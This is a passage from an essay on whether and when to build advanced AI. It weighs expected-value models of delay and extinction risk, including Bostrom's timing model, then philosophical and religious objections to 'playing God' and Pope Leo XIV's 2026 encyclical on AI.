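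The size and permanence of the harm matter too. If the harm were only 190, even a perfect test would only make up for what is lost by waiting. As in Jonas's argument, small or reversible harms give little reason to hold back.

### Extinction and unknown probabilities

A larger disaster strengthens the case for waiting, up to a point. If the harm is 10,000 instead of 1,000, waiting is better than building now even if the test catches only 2 per cent of dangerous systems. But with that test, waiting is worth minus 164.5 and building now is worth minus 405, so never building is better than either. The test would have to catch about 83 per cent of dangerous systems before the developer should build even one that had passed. With extinction at stake, the calculation therefore favours delay over building now, but favours refusal over both until the tests are very good.

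It is better to treat extinction as a very large but finite loss, although some people would call it infinitely bad. If the loss were infinite, every plan with any chance of extinction would have the same expected value, minus infinity, and a careful developer's plan would rank no higher than a reckless one's.

The 5 per cent in the example is also far more precise than any real estimate. With the original payoffs and the weaker test, building now is best if the chance of danger is below about 2 per cent. Between 2 and 15 per cent the developer should wait and test, and above 15 per cent it should not build. Two experts who put the danger at 3 and 12 per cent disagree by a factor of four, yet both should want to wait. If their estimates are 1 and 30 per cent, the first should favour building now and the second should oppose building.

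Maximin can be applied without their estimates. Under it, the developer should never build unless the test is perfect, since an imperfect one leaves some chance of the worst outcome. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) defends a less drastic rule, which gives bad outcomes extra weight, but not all the weight, even when the probabilities are known. If we apply this crudely by counting the disaster double, the value of building now falls from 45 to minus 5, while waiting for the weaker test is still worth 35.5. A moderately cautious person therefore has a strong reason to wait, without having to give up the technology.

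### The cost of delay

In the example, a year's delay loses a tenth of the benefit, which may greatly underestimate the loss. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on the dangers of AI, points out that about 170,000 people die every day, or some 62 million a year. He argues that superintelligence might cure all diseases and reverse ageing, so that "if nobody builds it, everyone dies" is as fair a warning as the claim that building it would kill everyone. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease considering a risky operation, and rejects the usual comparison with Russian roulette.

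His simplest model assumes that people alive today have an average of 40 years left. If superintelligence kept everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400 years left. A launch that kills everyone with probability x therefore gives them an average of 1,400 × (1 − x) years, which is more than 40 if x is below 97 per cent.

A second model lets safety research reduce the danger while people go on dying of other causes. The delay that maximises life expectancy is

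t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)],

where p is the initial risk of catastrophe, r is the rate at which safety work reduces it, and m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch (1/40 and 1/1,400). If the logarithm is zero or negative, the model recommends launching immediately. Take an initial risk of 50 per cent. If safety work halves the risk every year, the best delay is about four years. If the risk falls by a tenth each year, it is about nine years, and if it falls by only a hundredth, there should be no delay at all. Bostrom's model thus agrees with the simpler example that waiting has to buy something. It also accepts enormous risks. In the nine-year case, the launch still has almost a one in five chance of killing everyone.

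Bostrom also considers when a delay would help most. He expects safety research to go fastest once researchers have the finished system to study, so he suggests moving quickly until then and pausing briefly before full deployment. He would let test results determine the launch date rather than fix it in advance, though the tests he imagines are weak, since a system with a 10 per cent chance of causing catastrophe would pass nine times out of ten.

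Anyone who recommends a long delay has to justify it to the people who will die during it. Part of the justification is that the tolerable risk of 97 per cent depends on the assumed lifespan of 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the tolerable risk in the same model would fall to 33 per cent. The model also ignores how the deaths come about. Bostrom notes that x can stand for the expected share of the population that dies, so under the model, a launch that was certain to kill 97 per cent of humanity would be acceptable if the survivors lived for 1,400 years, a conclusion hardly anyone would accept.

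The comparison with surgery has another weakness, because a heart patient takes the risk for himself. Bostrom observes that the old and the sick would gain from an early launch, while the young and healthy would lose less by waiting. An early launch would therefore impose a risk on the second group for the benefit of the first, whether or not they agreed. A LessWrong commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* adds that people want things besides years of life, such as happy children and a world that does not end. The mathematician Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, reads Bostrom's paper as a case for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom, however, says that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

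The models count only people who are already alive, and their result depends mostly on this. More than twenty years earlier, in *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) counted everyone who might ever live. On his most conservative estimate, each second of delay in settling the nearby galaxies prevents more than ten trillion potential human lives. He still concluded that reducing the risk of extinction matters more than speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so even a long delay loses only a small part of the future, whereas extinction loses all of it. Reducing that risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

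The two papers are consistent, since the earlier one already said that people who care only about those alive now should put more weight on speed. In the online post of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom says he left out the other half of the analysis for length and might never return to it. The case against long delays is therefore strong for those who think only existing people matter, but weak for those who think, as Jonas did, that humanity ought to continue. Jonas could not prove that premise, but a utilitarian who values future lives can reach much the same conclusion about delay without his metaphysics.

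How much risk is worth accepting also depends on who decides. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) found that gambles with a risk of a few per cent could easily be rational for humanity as a whole, but that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept even riskier ones. Better safety techniques might then help little, because such actors could use them to launch sooner. Bostrom warns that a pause that comes too early may use up the public's patience, and that a badly designed one may move the work to less careful developers. Delay also fails to keep the choice open if a rival builds the system in the meantime.

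### Precaution applied to AI

Bostrom's plan for a late pause assumes that a company can safely keep a finished system while testing it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) calls for a halt before anyone has trained a dangerous system. It holds that even a 10 per cent chance of extinction justifies worldwide enforcement, and that governments should set conservative limits because nobody knows at what point systems become dangerous. A developer would have to show that it had stayed within these limits, and evidence that a particular model was harmless would matter little.

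*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) also calls for a halt, perhaps for decades, but acknowledges that the political will is missing. It mainly calls on governments and others to preserve the ability to halt, which it calls an Off Switch. This applies the idea of quasi-option value. People who disagree about the danger can all support building an Off Switch, because doing so does not yet require anyone to stop or to prove anything about a model. But it would achieve little if no government was ever prepared to use it.

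Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that international law already obliges states to regulate the risk of extinction from AI, even though scientists do not agree on its size. They base this duty on the human right to life and the precautionary principle, which they consider a general principle of international law. Because the duty falls on states, what a developer would have to prove depends on the rules each state adopts. The argument also requires the precautionary principle to be binding law, and lawyers still dispute the principle's exact content.

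Klotz (2026) argues in *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* that general intelligence is dangerous to the species that has it, so even an AI that did what its makers intended would carry the danger. He contrasts horseshoe crabs, which have lasted for more than 450 million years, with humans, who have existed for about 300,000 years and already threaten themselves. He concludes that anyone who creates a new kind of intelligent being has a duty of caution and is responsible for the conditions it needs to flourish. The evolutionary evidence is weak because Klotz compares whole groups of related animals with a single species, and he picks groups that survived, although countless unintelligent species have died out. However, the duty to care for a being one has made does not depend on that evidence.

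Precaution can pull a developer in two directions if an AI system might be conscious. *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness* (2026) examines the proposal that people should take cheap measures to protect any AI with a significant probability of sentience. It objects that nobody knows how to estimate that probability, so a developer could not show whether a system met the threshold. *A Human-centric Framework for Debating the Ethics of AI Consciousness Under Uncertainty* (2025) draws on the same precautionary tradition but argues that reducing risks to human society should come first. A limit on shutting a system down, for example, could be a protection under the first approach but a risk to avoid under the second, which is the conflict that Sunstein predicted.

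The worked example suggests a more definite burden of proof. With a benefit of 100 and a possible harm of 1,000, building is better than not building only if the chance of disaster is below about 9 per cent. If the harm is 10,000, the chance must be below 1 per cent. A developer who wanted to go ahead would have to show that the remaining risk was below the relevant figure, and that waiting longer would not reduce it enough to justify the delay. Someone must still decide how bad the disaster would be, because the size of the harm is an input to the calculation.

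## Respect for the given and the objection to playing God

Proving a technology safe would remove most of the case for waiting, but some people would still object. They believe it is better to accept certain things, such as a child's genetic make-up, than to redesign them, even if the redesign would harm nobody. Philosophers call such things "the given", meaning whatever people find in the world without choosing it. The argument developed mostly in debates about human genetics, and "playing God" became the popular name for ignoring it.

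### Sandel on life as a gift

In *The Case Against Perfection*, the American political philosopher Michael Sandel (2004) argues that using genetic enhancement to give a healthy child a better memory or stronger muscles would be wrong even if it were safe and available to everyone. He objects to the parents' "drive to mastery", which makes them forget that human powers are partly gifts, and he describes the result as a triumph of "dominion over reverence". He does not think unfairness explains the wrong, since some athletes already have better genes than others, or that the child's loss of freedom does, since nobody chooses their own genes. His idea of a gift does not require a giver, because, as Commonweal explains, we can call a musician gifted and mean only that the talent exceeds our control.

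His argument has roughly these premises:

1. People's talents, and their children's, are not wholly their own doing.
2. Awareness of this keeps people humble, limits how much they are responsible for, and gives the successful a reason to help the unlucky.
3. A society that routinely designed its children would lose this awareness.
4. That loss would outweigh the benefits of enhancement.

Sandel concludes that parents may cure their children but should not enhance them. He thinks parenthood teaches humility because parents love children whose traits they did not choose. He also thinks enhancement could make people responsible for more of their traits. A basketball coach can now blame a player for standing in the wrong place, and might one day blame him for being too short. Sandel compares solidarity in society to health insurance, in which the healthy subsidise the sick because nobody knows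 who will fall ill. If genetic tests could predict this, people with good genes would leave the scheme. He fears that people who saw their talents as achievements would similarly stop feeling that they owed anything to others.

The point about responsibility is the strongest. Once a treatment exists, declining it is also a choice that others can criticise, so only a limit that applies to everyone, not one family's restraint, could restore the old freedom from blame. The point about solidarity is weaker, because a designed child has not earned his talents either. He owes them to his parents and their doctors instead of to chance, and has as much reason to share the rewards as before. The third premise is a prediction, which Sandel supports mainly by pointing to parents who already push their children too hard.

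### Habermas on people designed by their parents' generation

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas looked for an objection that would not depend on any particular view of the good life, since citizens of a free society disagree about that. Habermas (2003), in *The Future of Human Nature*, worries about actions that run in one direction only, from one generation to the next, so that nobody can call the people responsible to account. His argument goes roughly as follows:

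1. To live together as moral equals, people must each be able to see themselves as the author of their own life and as equal to others by birth.
2. They can do this only if their basic nature has grown, without another person having made it to a plan.
3. Enhancement before birth makes part of a person's nature to someone else's plan.

Enhancement therefore threatens the equality on which a free society rests. According to Metapsychology's *The Future of Human Nature*, treating very serious disabilities is different because we can assume that the future person would consent.

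According to Herissone-Kelly (2012) in *Habermas, Human Agency, and Human Genetic Enhancement*, the bioethicist John Harris called the book "crushingly conservative". Harris points out that parents and teachers already shape children profoundly, so if such influence destroyed autonomy, nobody would ever have been autonomous. Sandel adds that designing children's genes doesn't take a choice away from them, because no child chooses their own genes. Genes also don't determine how a child will live, so a child with genes for sprinting may prefer chess.

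A defender of the objection could reply that a child can argue with a piano teacher and later give up the piano, but cannot argue with a gene. This is equally true of genes that nobody selected, so the objection has to rest on the parents' intention. A daughter who knows that her parents selected her genes for running may find it hard to think of running as her own idea. Psychologists would have to study whether she would feel less free. Herissone-Kelly shares Habermas's unease but finds that Habermas keeps restating the claim without fully explaining it.

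Herissone-Kelly tries to repair the argument by considering adults who enhance themselves. Part of the point of running a four-minute mile is to be the one who runs it. Someone in motorised leg casings would cover the distance in time but miss that point, and Herissone-Kelly feels much the same about someone who had bought the genetic potential. He admits this looks paradoxical, since actions would be our own when they come from abilities nobody chose, but not when they come from abilities we chose ourselves. The comparison is also imperfect, because the casings do the runner's work, whereas the enhanced runner would still have to train.

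### Kass on repugnance

The birth of Dolly, the first sheep cloned from an adult, prompted Leon Kass, a physician and biochemist at the University of Chicago, to argue for a ban on cloning human beings. In *The Wisdom of Repugnance*, Kass (1998) names Jonas among those who had opposed human cloning 25 years earlier, and complains that bioethicists have since come to approve whatever scientists invent. He starts from the premise that widespread horror at a practice is evidence that it violates something valuable. People of nearly every outlook feel such horror at human cloning, he says, so its supporters have to show that the horror is mere timidity or superstition.

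Kass concedes that "revulsion is not an argument" and that people now calmly accept some things that used to disgust them. But he asks whether anyone can fully explain what is wrong with incest between a father and a consenting adult daughter. He says that being unable to explain it would not make our horror at it less trustworthy.

Revulsion deserves some weight as evidence, because people often notice a wrong before they can explain it. But it is unreliable. Many Americans once felt revulsion at interracial marriage. Kass needs a way to tell wise revulsion from prejudice, and any such test would have to use reasons other than the revulsion itself.

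Kass comes close to admitting this when he answers a friend's challenge. The friend asked whether Kass would have to defend asexual reproduction as natural if human beings had always reproduced that way and someone now invented sex. Kass replies that human life could never have arisen without sexual reproduction, which makes animals look outward for a partner and so prepares the way for love and society. This reply defends sex for what it makes possible rather than for being natural. His more specific objections to cloning are also ordinary arguments. He says that a clone would be confused about who he was, that procreation would turn into manufacture, and that the cloners would have a despot's power over the cloned. Repugnance may have led Kass to these arguments, much as Jonas wanted fear to guide inquiry, but his case depends on the arguments themselves.

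### Three complaints in one phrase

Kass lists "man playing God" among the things that repel people about cloning. The phrase seems to have entered these debates through medicine, where doctors had to decide which patients would receive scarce treatment (Simons, 2022, *Playing God*). Many philosophers dismiss it as meaningless, but the biologist James Watson embraced it, asking who would play God if scientists did not. The objection is easier to assess if we separate three complaints that people use it to make.

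Some people who object to playing God mean that the developer is taking on a role no human being can fill. Deciding who will live, or what kinds of people there will be, seems to require perfect goodness and a right to rule. An atheist can make this objection too. As the philosopher Coady argues in a passage that Simons quotes, one can list the attributes God would have if he existed, and object when people act as though they had them. But a doctor with two dying patients and one machine cannot avoid the role, since leaving the machine idle would also be a decision. In such cases the objection can only support humility and a fair procedure. It supports refusal when the choice is avoidable, as with a technology that nobody has built yet.

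Others who object to playing God mean that the developer is entering territory that does not belong to human beings. Clive Hamilton makes this objection to plans to engineer the climate. Making the technology safer does not answer the objection, because it is not about safety. Its weakness is that someone has to decide where the boundary of that territory lies, and people have moved it many times. Critics suspect that the boundary only marks what human beings cannot yet control.

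The remaining objection is that developers lack the knowledge that playing God would require. Living things and ecosystems evolve, and they behave in ways that nobody can predict from their parts. This is a popular version of Jonas's argument, and it is no longer persuasive where developers know enough to foresee the effects of what they can do.

A company that answers the charge of playing God with extensive test results has therefore addressed only one of the three complaints. It could partly answer the complaint about its role by giving other people a say in the decision.

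### Why refutation does not make it go away

Simons explains the boundary differently, arguing that nature often has only gradual transitions where a society needs a sharp line. Doctors who study brain death know that dying is a process with a large grey area, but the law must treat each person as either alive or dead. The line between persons and things is similarly unclear, since people in a coma lack many of the properties philosophers have used to define a person. No further research will show where such a line "really" falls. Societies draw it anyway, and religion has traditionally given these lines an authority that stopped people from endlessly reopening the question.

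On this view, scientists play God when they cross such a line or erase it. When the American biologist Craig Venter set out to create synthetic life, campaigners at the ETC Group announced that God had competition. They could object that Venter was disturbing the line between living and manufactured things, and that nobody had authorised him to replace it, without assuming that life has a secret essence.

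This explains why the objection persists even after critics prove that the line between natural and artificial is a convention, which Simons already accepts. We can criticise one line by appeal to another, for example by showing that our idea of nature leads us to harm persons, but we could not abandon all of them at once, because we would have nothing left to judge by. Simons thinks people give up such a line less because they lose an argument than because they come to see the matter differently, in something like a religious conversion. He advises scientists who want acceptance to tell better stories about their work. A synthetic biologist who talks of "creation 2.0" invites the charge of playing God, while one who describes the same work as a continuation of ancient practices may avoid it.

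That advice shows the limit of the theory, because a good story could win acceptance for a harmful technology as easily as for a harmless one. Simons does not say which lines should be kept. He does show that a company that redraws a line is making a decision for a whole society, which is a reason to share control of that decision even if the new line is better.

### The reversal test

In *The Reversal Test*, Bostrom and Ord (2006) suspect that much opposition to human enhancement comes from status quo bias, an irrational preference for things as they are. They cite a survey of Californian electricity customers. About 60 per cent of those with reliable service chose to keep it, and 6 per cent preferred the cheaper, less reliable service that other customers had. Among those with the less reliable service, 58 per cent chose to keep it, and again only 6 per cent wanted to switch.

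To detect status quo bias, Bostrom and Ord ask anyone who opposes a change whether the opposite change would be good. If someone thinks raising human intelligence would make the world worse, do they also think lowering it would make the world better? Someone who answers no has to explain why the present level is the best one available. Sometimes there is a good explanation. Evolution has probably given the human heart about the right size for the body, and making everyone four inches taller would mean replacing a lot of clothes and buildings for no obvious benefit. Bostrom and Ord do not think any such explanation works for intelligence.

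They also have a version for people who worry about the risks and costs of changing. In it, a poison in the water is about to cause everyone mild brain damage, and a safe gene therapy would raise intelligence by just enough to compensate. Most people would take the therapy. Years later the poison disappears, leaving everyone cleverer than before. Hardly anyone would want to put the poison back, so the extra intelligence seems to have been good all along.

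The test poses a problem for some opponents of enhancement. The President's Council on Bioethics, in a report with a foreword by Kass, worried that much longer lives might be worth less to those who lived them. But it also said that it would not shorten lives if it could, and that it did not consider the present lifespan ideal. Bostrom and Ord reply that the Council should then have explained why we should keep the present lifespan.

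Sandel has better answers. He thinks ambitious parents already control their children too much, so he can say that less control would be an improvement, and Bostrom and Ord concede that his view may pass their test. He could also say that he values the fact that nobody selected the present level of intelligence, not the level itself, so lowering it on purpose would be as much an act of mastery as raising it. In the story of the poison, people set out to heal themselves and became cleverer by accident, so he could accept the result without approving of a plan to achieve it. These answers work because Bostrom and Ord test only claims about consequences. The answers do not support his prediction that enhancement would damage solidarity, which is a claim about consequences and needs evidence.

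### Disease is also given

Nobody chooses muscular dystrophy, so if people should accept what is given, it seems that they should accept that too. Sandel replies that medicine "does not desecrate nature but honors it", because healing lets a child's natural capacities flourish. This is sensible, but it means that being given is not enough reason to accept something. Sandel now needs an idea of health to decide which unchosen things to protect and which to fight.

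His own examples show how hard it is to draw that line. American doctors gave growth hormone to children who lacked it, and parents of short but healthy boys asked why the cause of a child's shortness should matter when the teasing was the same. By 1996, children with no medical problem accounted for 40 per cent of prescriptions. Regulators later approved the hormone for healthy children expected to be among the shortest 1 per cent of adults. A drug for the forgetfulness of old age and a treatment for ageing itself would also be borderline cases.

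Sandel could say that he objects to an attitude, and that parents who want a cure are not trying to master anything. But judging cases by attitude does not divide them in the same way as judging them by health. Some parents might seek a better memory for their child out of kindness, while others might pursue a cure in a domineering way. A more modest reply is that being unchosen gives a thing some claim to be left alone, but that serious suffering easily overrides this claim. That makes the argument defensible, but it turns respect for the given into one consideration among several. It can be enough to decide against making a healthy child taller, but it is unlikely to outweigh the reasons for curing a fatal disease.

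### What Americans think about playing God

Waytz and Young (2019), in *Aversion to playing God and moral condemnation of technology and science*, ran what they believe were the first systematic experiments on the subject. They recruited 3,701 US residents online for seven studies and analysed the answers of 3,554. In the first study, one group rated how much each of 19 scientific procedures, such as human cloning, involved playing God, and another group rated how acceptable each procedure was. The more a procedure seemed like playing God to the first group, the less acceptable the second group tended to find it (the correlation was −0.50).

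The second study asked the same people for both ratings. The correlation was −0.45 for genetically modified organisms, −0.43 for childhood vaccines, −0.25 for autonomous military drones and −0.17 for technologies that warm the climate. The wording probably inflated these correlations, because participants read a definition of playing God that included interfering in matters beyond the "appropriate" sphere of human influence. Anyone who thought vaccination inappropriate therefore already had a reason to call it playing God.

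Waytz and Young then built a scale from seven statements, which people rated from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". The first six are that it is bothersome when humans try to take God's role, that playing God is wrong, that a higher power should control some situations, that a non-human authority should govern some domains, that decisions about life and death are better left to God, and that some matters lie beyond human influence. The seventh, that humans should be free to intervene in everything, is scored in reverse. The researchers compared the scores with how people divided government budgets and small sums of real money.

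| What participants funded | Link with aversion to playing God |
|---|---|
| National Science Foundation | −0.30 |
| Department of Defense | +0.21 |
| Federal prisons | +0.12 |
| Stem cell research charity | −0.13 |
| Genetically modified rice charity, compared with a rival | −0.13 |

A figure of −0.30 means that people one standard deviation higher on the scale gave 0.30 standard deviations less. Aversion to playing God accounts for about 9 per cent of the variation in science funding, but under 2 per cent for each of the two charities. The donation results are also fragile, because those in the stem cell study depend on 11 donors with extreme choices for their significance, and the link with the rice charity loses significance after controls for politics and religion. Still, the more averse participants leaned towards the rival of the rice charity, even though participants had read that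 the modified rice was the better remedy for vitamin A deficiency and that Nobel laureates endorsed it.

Participants also compared an established medical procedure with a new one that reduced its known risks. They rated the new one slightly more like playing God (3.36 against 3.09 on a seven-point scale) and slightly less acceptable (5.08 against 5.26). A general dislike of change doesn't explain this, since people in a later study preferred a new way of sentencing drug offenders to the old one. In the final experiment, some participants first described a time when they or someone they knew had played God. They then rated the 19 procedures about 0.2 points more acceptable than people who had described cooking a meal. Those who could not think of an example were left out of the analysis, which may have removed some of the people most troubled by the idea.

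These findings suggest that proof of safety will not end public resistance to a technology, and that resistance may soften as people get used to it. They cannot show whether the resistance is right, because a survey records what people condemn, not whether they have good reason to. A supporter of enhancement will say that if remembering an old anecdote can change a moral judgement, the judgement was never worth much. Kass would answer with the line he quotes from Dostoyevsky, that man gets used to everything. The scale also mixes complaints about roles with complaints about boundaries, so a developer cannot tell from a high score which of them to answer.

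Waytz and Young expect the aversion to also influence public opposition to AI and robots. Their only evidence close to AI is the result for drones, which they collected before chatbots were widely used.

### Whether AI has anything given to respect

Times Higher Education's *Will we be the authors of our lives?* quotes Habermas's fear that organic nature, which had always been given, was moving into "the realm of artefacts". An AI model is an artefact from the start, so developers who change its abilities don't override anything they were given. Respect for the given therefore offers no direct objection to building a more capable model.

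The objection can still apply to what AI does to human life. Sandel reports that on some sports teams, players who take the field without stimulants are criticized for "playing naked". An office worker who prefers to write without AI could soon be in the same position. Herissone-Kelly observes that a degree matters to a student partly because she earned it, and that a student who plagiarizes has not earned hers. The same is true of a student whose thesis was written by a chatbot. These are reasons to limit particular uses of AI, but they would not justify stopping its development.

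The objection to playing God applies more widely, because two of its three meanings concern the builders rather than what they build. A few people at a company may be making choices for everyone, and they may not know what their system will do. The complaint about boundaries also applies in Simons's version, because a machine that talks like a person blurs the line between persons and things, and rights and duties depend on that line.

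The reversal test is a weaker objection to restraint in AI than it was to restraint in genetics. Bostrom and Ord say that the test is less conclusive about very large changes, because a wide range of possible levels is more likely to include the best one than a narrow range is. Someone who opposes superintelligence therefore does not have to prove that AI's current level of capability is ideal.

Habermas's argument would apply directly to AI if a model were ever a moral agent, because people would have designed it completely and without its consent. If he is right that nobody can live as an equal if others designed their nature, that is a strong reason never to create such a model. Anyone who thinks the model could still live as our equal has to explain why a child with a few chosen genes could not.

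## Religious arguments for limits on human power

Sandel called human talents gifts without saying who had given them. Jews, Christians and Muslims believe that God did, which adds a duty to answer to God for how people use them. Buddhists do not believe in a creator, and their argument for restraint starts from the mind of the person acting. Pope Leo XIV applied the Christian arguments to AI in his 2026 encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas*, a formal letter setting out Church teaching.

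### Power held in trust

Stewardship is the idea that people hold the world, or their powers, in trust and must answer for their use. In Genesis, God tells the first human beings to subdue the earth, but he also puts Adam in a garden to work it and look after it. In Leviticus, he forbids the Israelites to sell land permanently, because the land is his and they are only guests on it. The argument from stewardship runs roughly as follows:

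1. The world, and people's power over it, belong to God.
2. God lets people use them for the good of others as well as themselves, including those who come later.
3. Trustees may not ruin what they hold for someone else, or stake it on a gamble of their own.

People must therefore give up some uses of their power that would benefit them.

The Qur'an calls such a trust *amana*. God offers it to the heavens, the earth and the mountains, which refuse it out of fear. The human being accepts it, and the verse calls him unjust and ignorant. This is close to Jonas's worry about creatures who take on more power than they understand. Another passage says that God set up the balance, *mizan*, and warns people not to overstep it. This allows use within limits, so a Muslim developer could accept the verse and build AI, but would still have to work out where those limits are.

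Sacks also thinks that civilisations at the height of their powers find it hard to keep a sense of limits, because each believes that it alone is immune to decline. He thinks this is most likely when people lose their sense of awe, and he quotes Alexis de Tocqueville, the nineteenth-century French political writer, who held that people who stop thinking about life after death easily become indifferent to the future. Tocqueville's claim is doubtful as a general rule, because Jonas and Bostrom both argued for protecting distant generations without relying on an afterlife, and a believer who expects the world to end soon may care little about the next century. It is more plausible to claim only that people need habits that make them think beyond their own lifetimes. Religions have many of these, as well as customs such as the Sabbath that make people stop work.

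Stewardship can also be a reason to act. In Jesus's parable of the talents, a master leaves money with three servants. Two trade with their shares and double them. The third buries his for fear of losing it, and the master condemns him. A company could cite the parable as a reason to release a medical AI quickly. But the servants could lose only the money their master had given them, whereas a developer of frontier AI may be risking other people's lives, which nobody entrusted to it.

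### Idols that can speak

The argument against idolatry starts from the premise that only God deserves worship and complete trust. Things that people make are less than their makers, so people who serve what they have made reverse the proper order and give up their own judgement. Psalm 115 mocks idols for having mouths but being unable to speak, a taunt that no longer works because chatbots can speak. The New Atlantis' *We Must Steward, Not Subjugate Nor Worship AI* suggests that the future will look more like the Book of Revelation, in which an image speaks and has those who refuse to worship it killed. The psalm also warns that those who make idols, and those who trust in them, become like them, and this warning applies whether or not the idol can speak.

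Few people literally worship computers. An article in The New Atlantis mentions The Way of the Future, a virtual church that a Google engineer opened in 2015 and that closed in 2021 after attracting publicity but few members. The article's larger worry is that people give themselves over to whatever occupies their attention, and a machine that sounds like a friend could occupy a great deal of it. The article also warns against the opposite fault, domination. Someone who gets used to commanding a lifelike android may start to treat people the same way, just as Thomas Jefferson thought that the children of slaveowners learned tyranny by watching their parents.

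The New Atlantis therefore recommends stewardship as a middle course between worshipping AI and subjugating it. On this view, people should refuse lifelike androids and implants that join brains to computers, but could welcome a robot that does the laundry or a program that teaches any subject. The objection to androids is that they would harm their owners' character, so a manufacturer could not answer it by proving that its android never injured anyone. A comparison with slavery cannot settle whether androids have this effect, which is a question for psychologists.

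In October 2026 Pope Leo told a group of AI scientists that machines are "tools, not persons", according to Catholic Culture's *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development*. He warned that giving AI systems legal personhood could hide human responsibility and leave injured people facing "a faceless entity". This is a more practical, legal version of the argument against idolatry. If people treat a model as the one that decided, the company that built it can escape blame. But this does not show that an AI system could never have interests that deserve protection, since the law already protects dogs from cruelty while holding their owners liable for bites.

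### Intention and non-harm

A Buddhist teacher writing in *Tricycle*, an American Buddhist magazine, begins with *appamada*, usually translated as vigilance or conscientiousness. It means living by a vow not to harm, noticing when one is causing harm, and choosing to correct course. The teacher distinguishes intention, which is deliberate, from motivation, which may be unconscious. Someone can sincerely intend to cure diseases and still be driven by ambition. Greed and fear also distort how people see the world, so developers who do not know their own motives are likely to misjudge what their work will do. The teacher asks them to free themselves of self-interest and of "hedonic curiosity", although scientists usually consider curiosity a virtue.

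Christopher Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed about the motives when he spoke at the presentation of Leo's encyclical. According to *In first encyclical, Pope Leo urges world to 'disarm' AI*, an article from the American bishops' conference (USCCB), he said that ambition, competition and financial pressure influence developers, and that AI companies need informed critics to tell them when they are failing. Outside critics are a sensible remedy because people are bad at noticing motives they would prefer not to have.

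One weak point of the Buddhist argument is that it relies on correcting course, which is possible only if the harm can be reversed. In the teacher's own comparison, an American general admitted in the 1980s that the United States had taken up nuclear power without ever having a plan for the waste. Heedfulness afterward would not have helped much, so the vow needs something like Jonas's rule for irreversible acts.

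Regulators also cannot inspect intentions, and a company's motives do not determine whether its product is safe. The teacher partly answers this by asking for changes that outsiders could see, including "wise friction" inside the organisations that develop AI and cooperation between developers modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory. If companies shared the work, they would have less reason to race, whatever their motives.

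### Babel and Jerusalem in *Magnifica Humanitas*

Leo XIV signed the encyclical on 15 May 2026, the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII's encyclical on the condition of industrial workers. He presented it in person ten days later (Holy See Press Office, *Presentation of the Encyclical Letter "Magnifica Humanitas" of Pope Leo XIV*, 2026). *Magnifica Humanitas* (Leo XIV, 2026) opens with "a pivotal choice" between building a new Tower of Babel and building a city where God and humanity live together.

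In Genesis, the people of Babel share one language and decide to build a tower that reaches the heavens, to make a name for themselves and avoid being scattered. God confuses their speech and scatters them. Genesis doesn't specify what they did wrong, but a rabbinic legend offers an answer: the builders wept when a brick fell from the tower, but nobody cared when a worker fell. Pope Leo XIV focuses on the single language. In a passage quoted by America Magazine (2026), he attacks the pretence that one language, "even a digital one", can turn everything, including the mystery of the person, into data and performance. The National Catholic Reporter reads his Babel as a symbol of a civilisation of concentrated power, self-sufficiency and technical mastery.

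Leo contrasts Babel with the rebuilding of Jerusalem's walls under Nehemiah in the fifth century BC. Nehemiah gave each family its own section of wall, and Leo praises him for listening to their concerns instead of imposing solutions from above. ICLRS's *Building Babel or Rebuilding Jerusalem* (2026) explains that paragraph 90 describes AI as a construction site where believers can and must choose which projects to join and how to work on them. Leo returns to the contrast in paragraphs 129 and 130, using Augustine's idea that love of self builds one city and love of God another. Someone who accepts this view has to ask who is building a project, and for whom, before asking how large it is.

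Nehemiah is an awkward model, and America Magazine says that his story raises difficult questions. He governs with the Persian king's authority, tells his opponents that they have no share in Jerusalem, and at the end of the book curses and beats men who have married foreign women. Leo's picture of shared work is accurate, since the book lists the families and their sections of wall. But the story shows that people can divide the labour fairly and still build a city that excludes their neighbours. AI companies that shared control with each other could also exclude everyone else.

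Paragraphs 92 to 94 discuss the technocratic paradigm, a term from Pope Francis's encyclical *Laudato Si'* for making decisions by efficiency, control and profit alone. Rowlands (2026), who spoke at the presentation, describes it as measuring human worth by utility. In passages quoted by the Washington Examiner, Leo says that once efficiency becomes the standard for everything, it begins to determine "what matters and what can be discarded". Suppose a hospital buys an AI system to shorten appointments and judges it by the minutes saved. A frightened patient's questions lengthen the appointment, so answering them counts against the doctor, even though nobody decided that the questions were worthless.

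This criticism applies only to some calculations. The hospital could also survey its patients, and a good cost-benefit analysis would include the results. The technocratic paradigm sets in when people treat what they could not measure as worthless.

Leo also rejects the idea that technology is "simply a tool" and therefore morally neutral. He argues in the encyclical that a machine's makers bear responsibility because they build a view of human beings into its design and data. This is compatible with what he told the scientists in October, though it seems to contradict it, because his point then was that the machine itself cannot bear responsibility.

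### Alignment, disarmament and the duty of developers

In paragraph 107 of *Magnifica Humanitas*, Pope Leo XIV says that people should not be satisfied with calling for "the moralization of machines", his phrase for aligning AI with human values. AI companies usually present alignment as the main safety problem. Universitas' *Excerpts from Pope Leo XIV's first encyclical, Magnifica Humanitas* says that he also requires open ethical debate. Even a perfectly aligned model would follow somebody's values, and the engineers who aligned it would have had no special authority to choose them. A model could also do what its developer intended and still put millions of people out of work.

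A safety researcher could answer that alignment has to come first, because open debate about a model's values achieves nothing if nobody can make the model follow them. Leo can accept this, but he objects to stopping at alignment and requires that control be shared.

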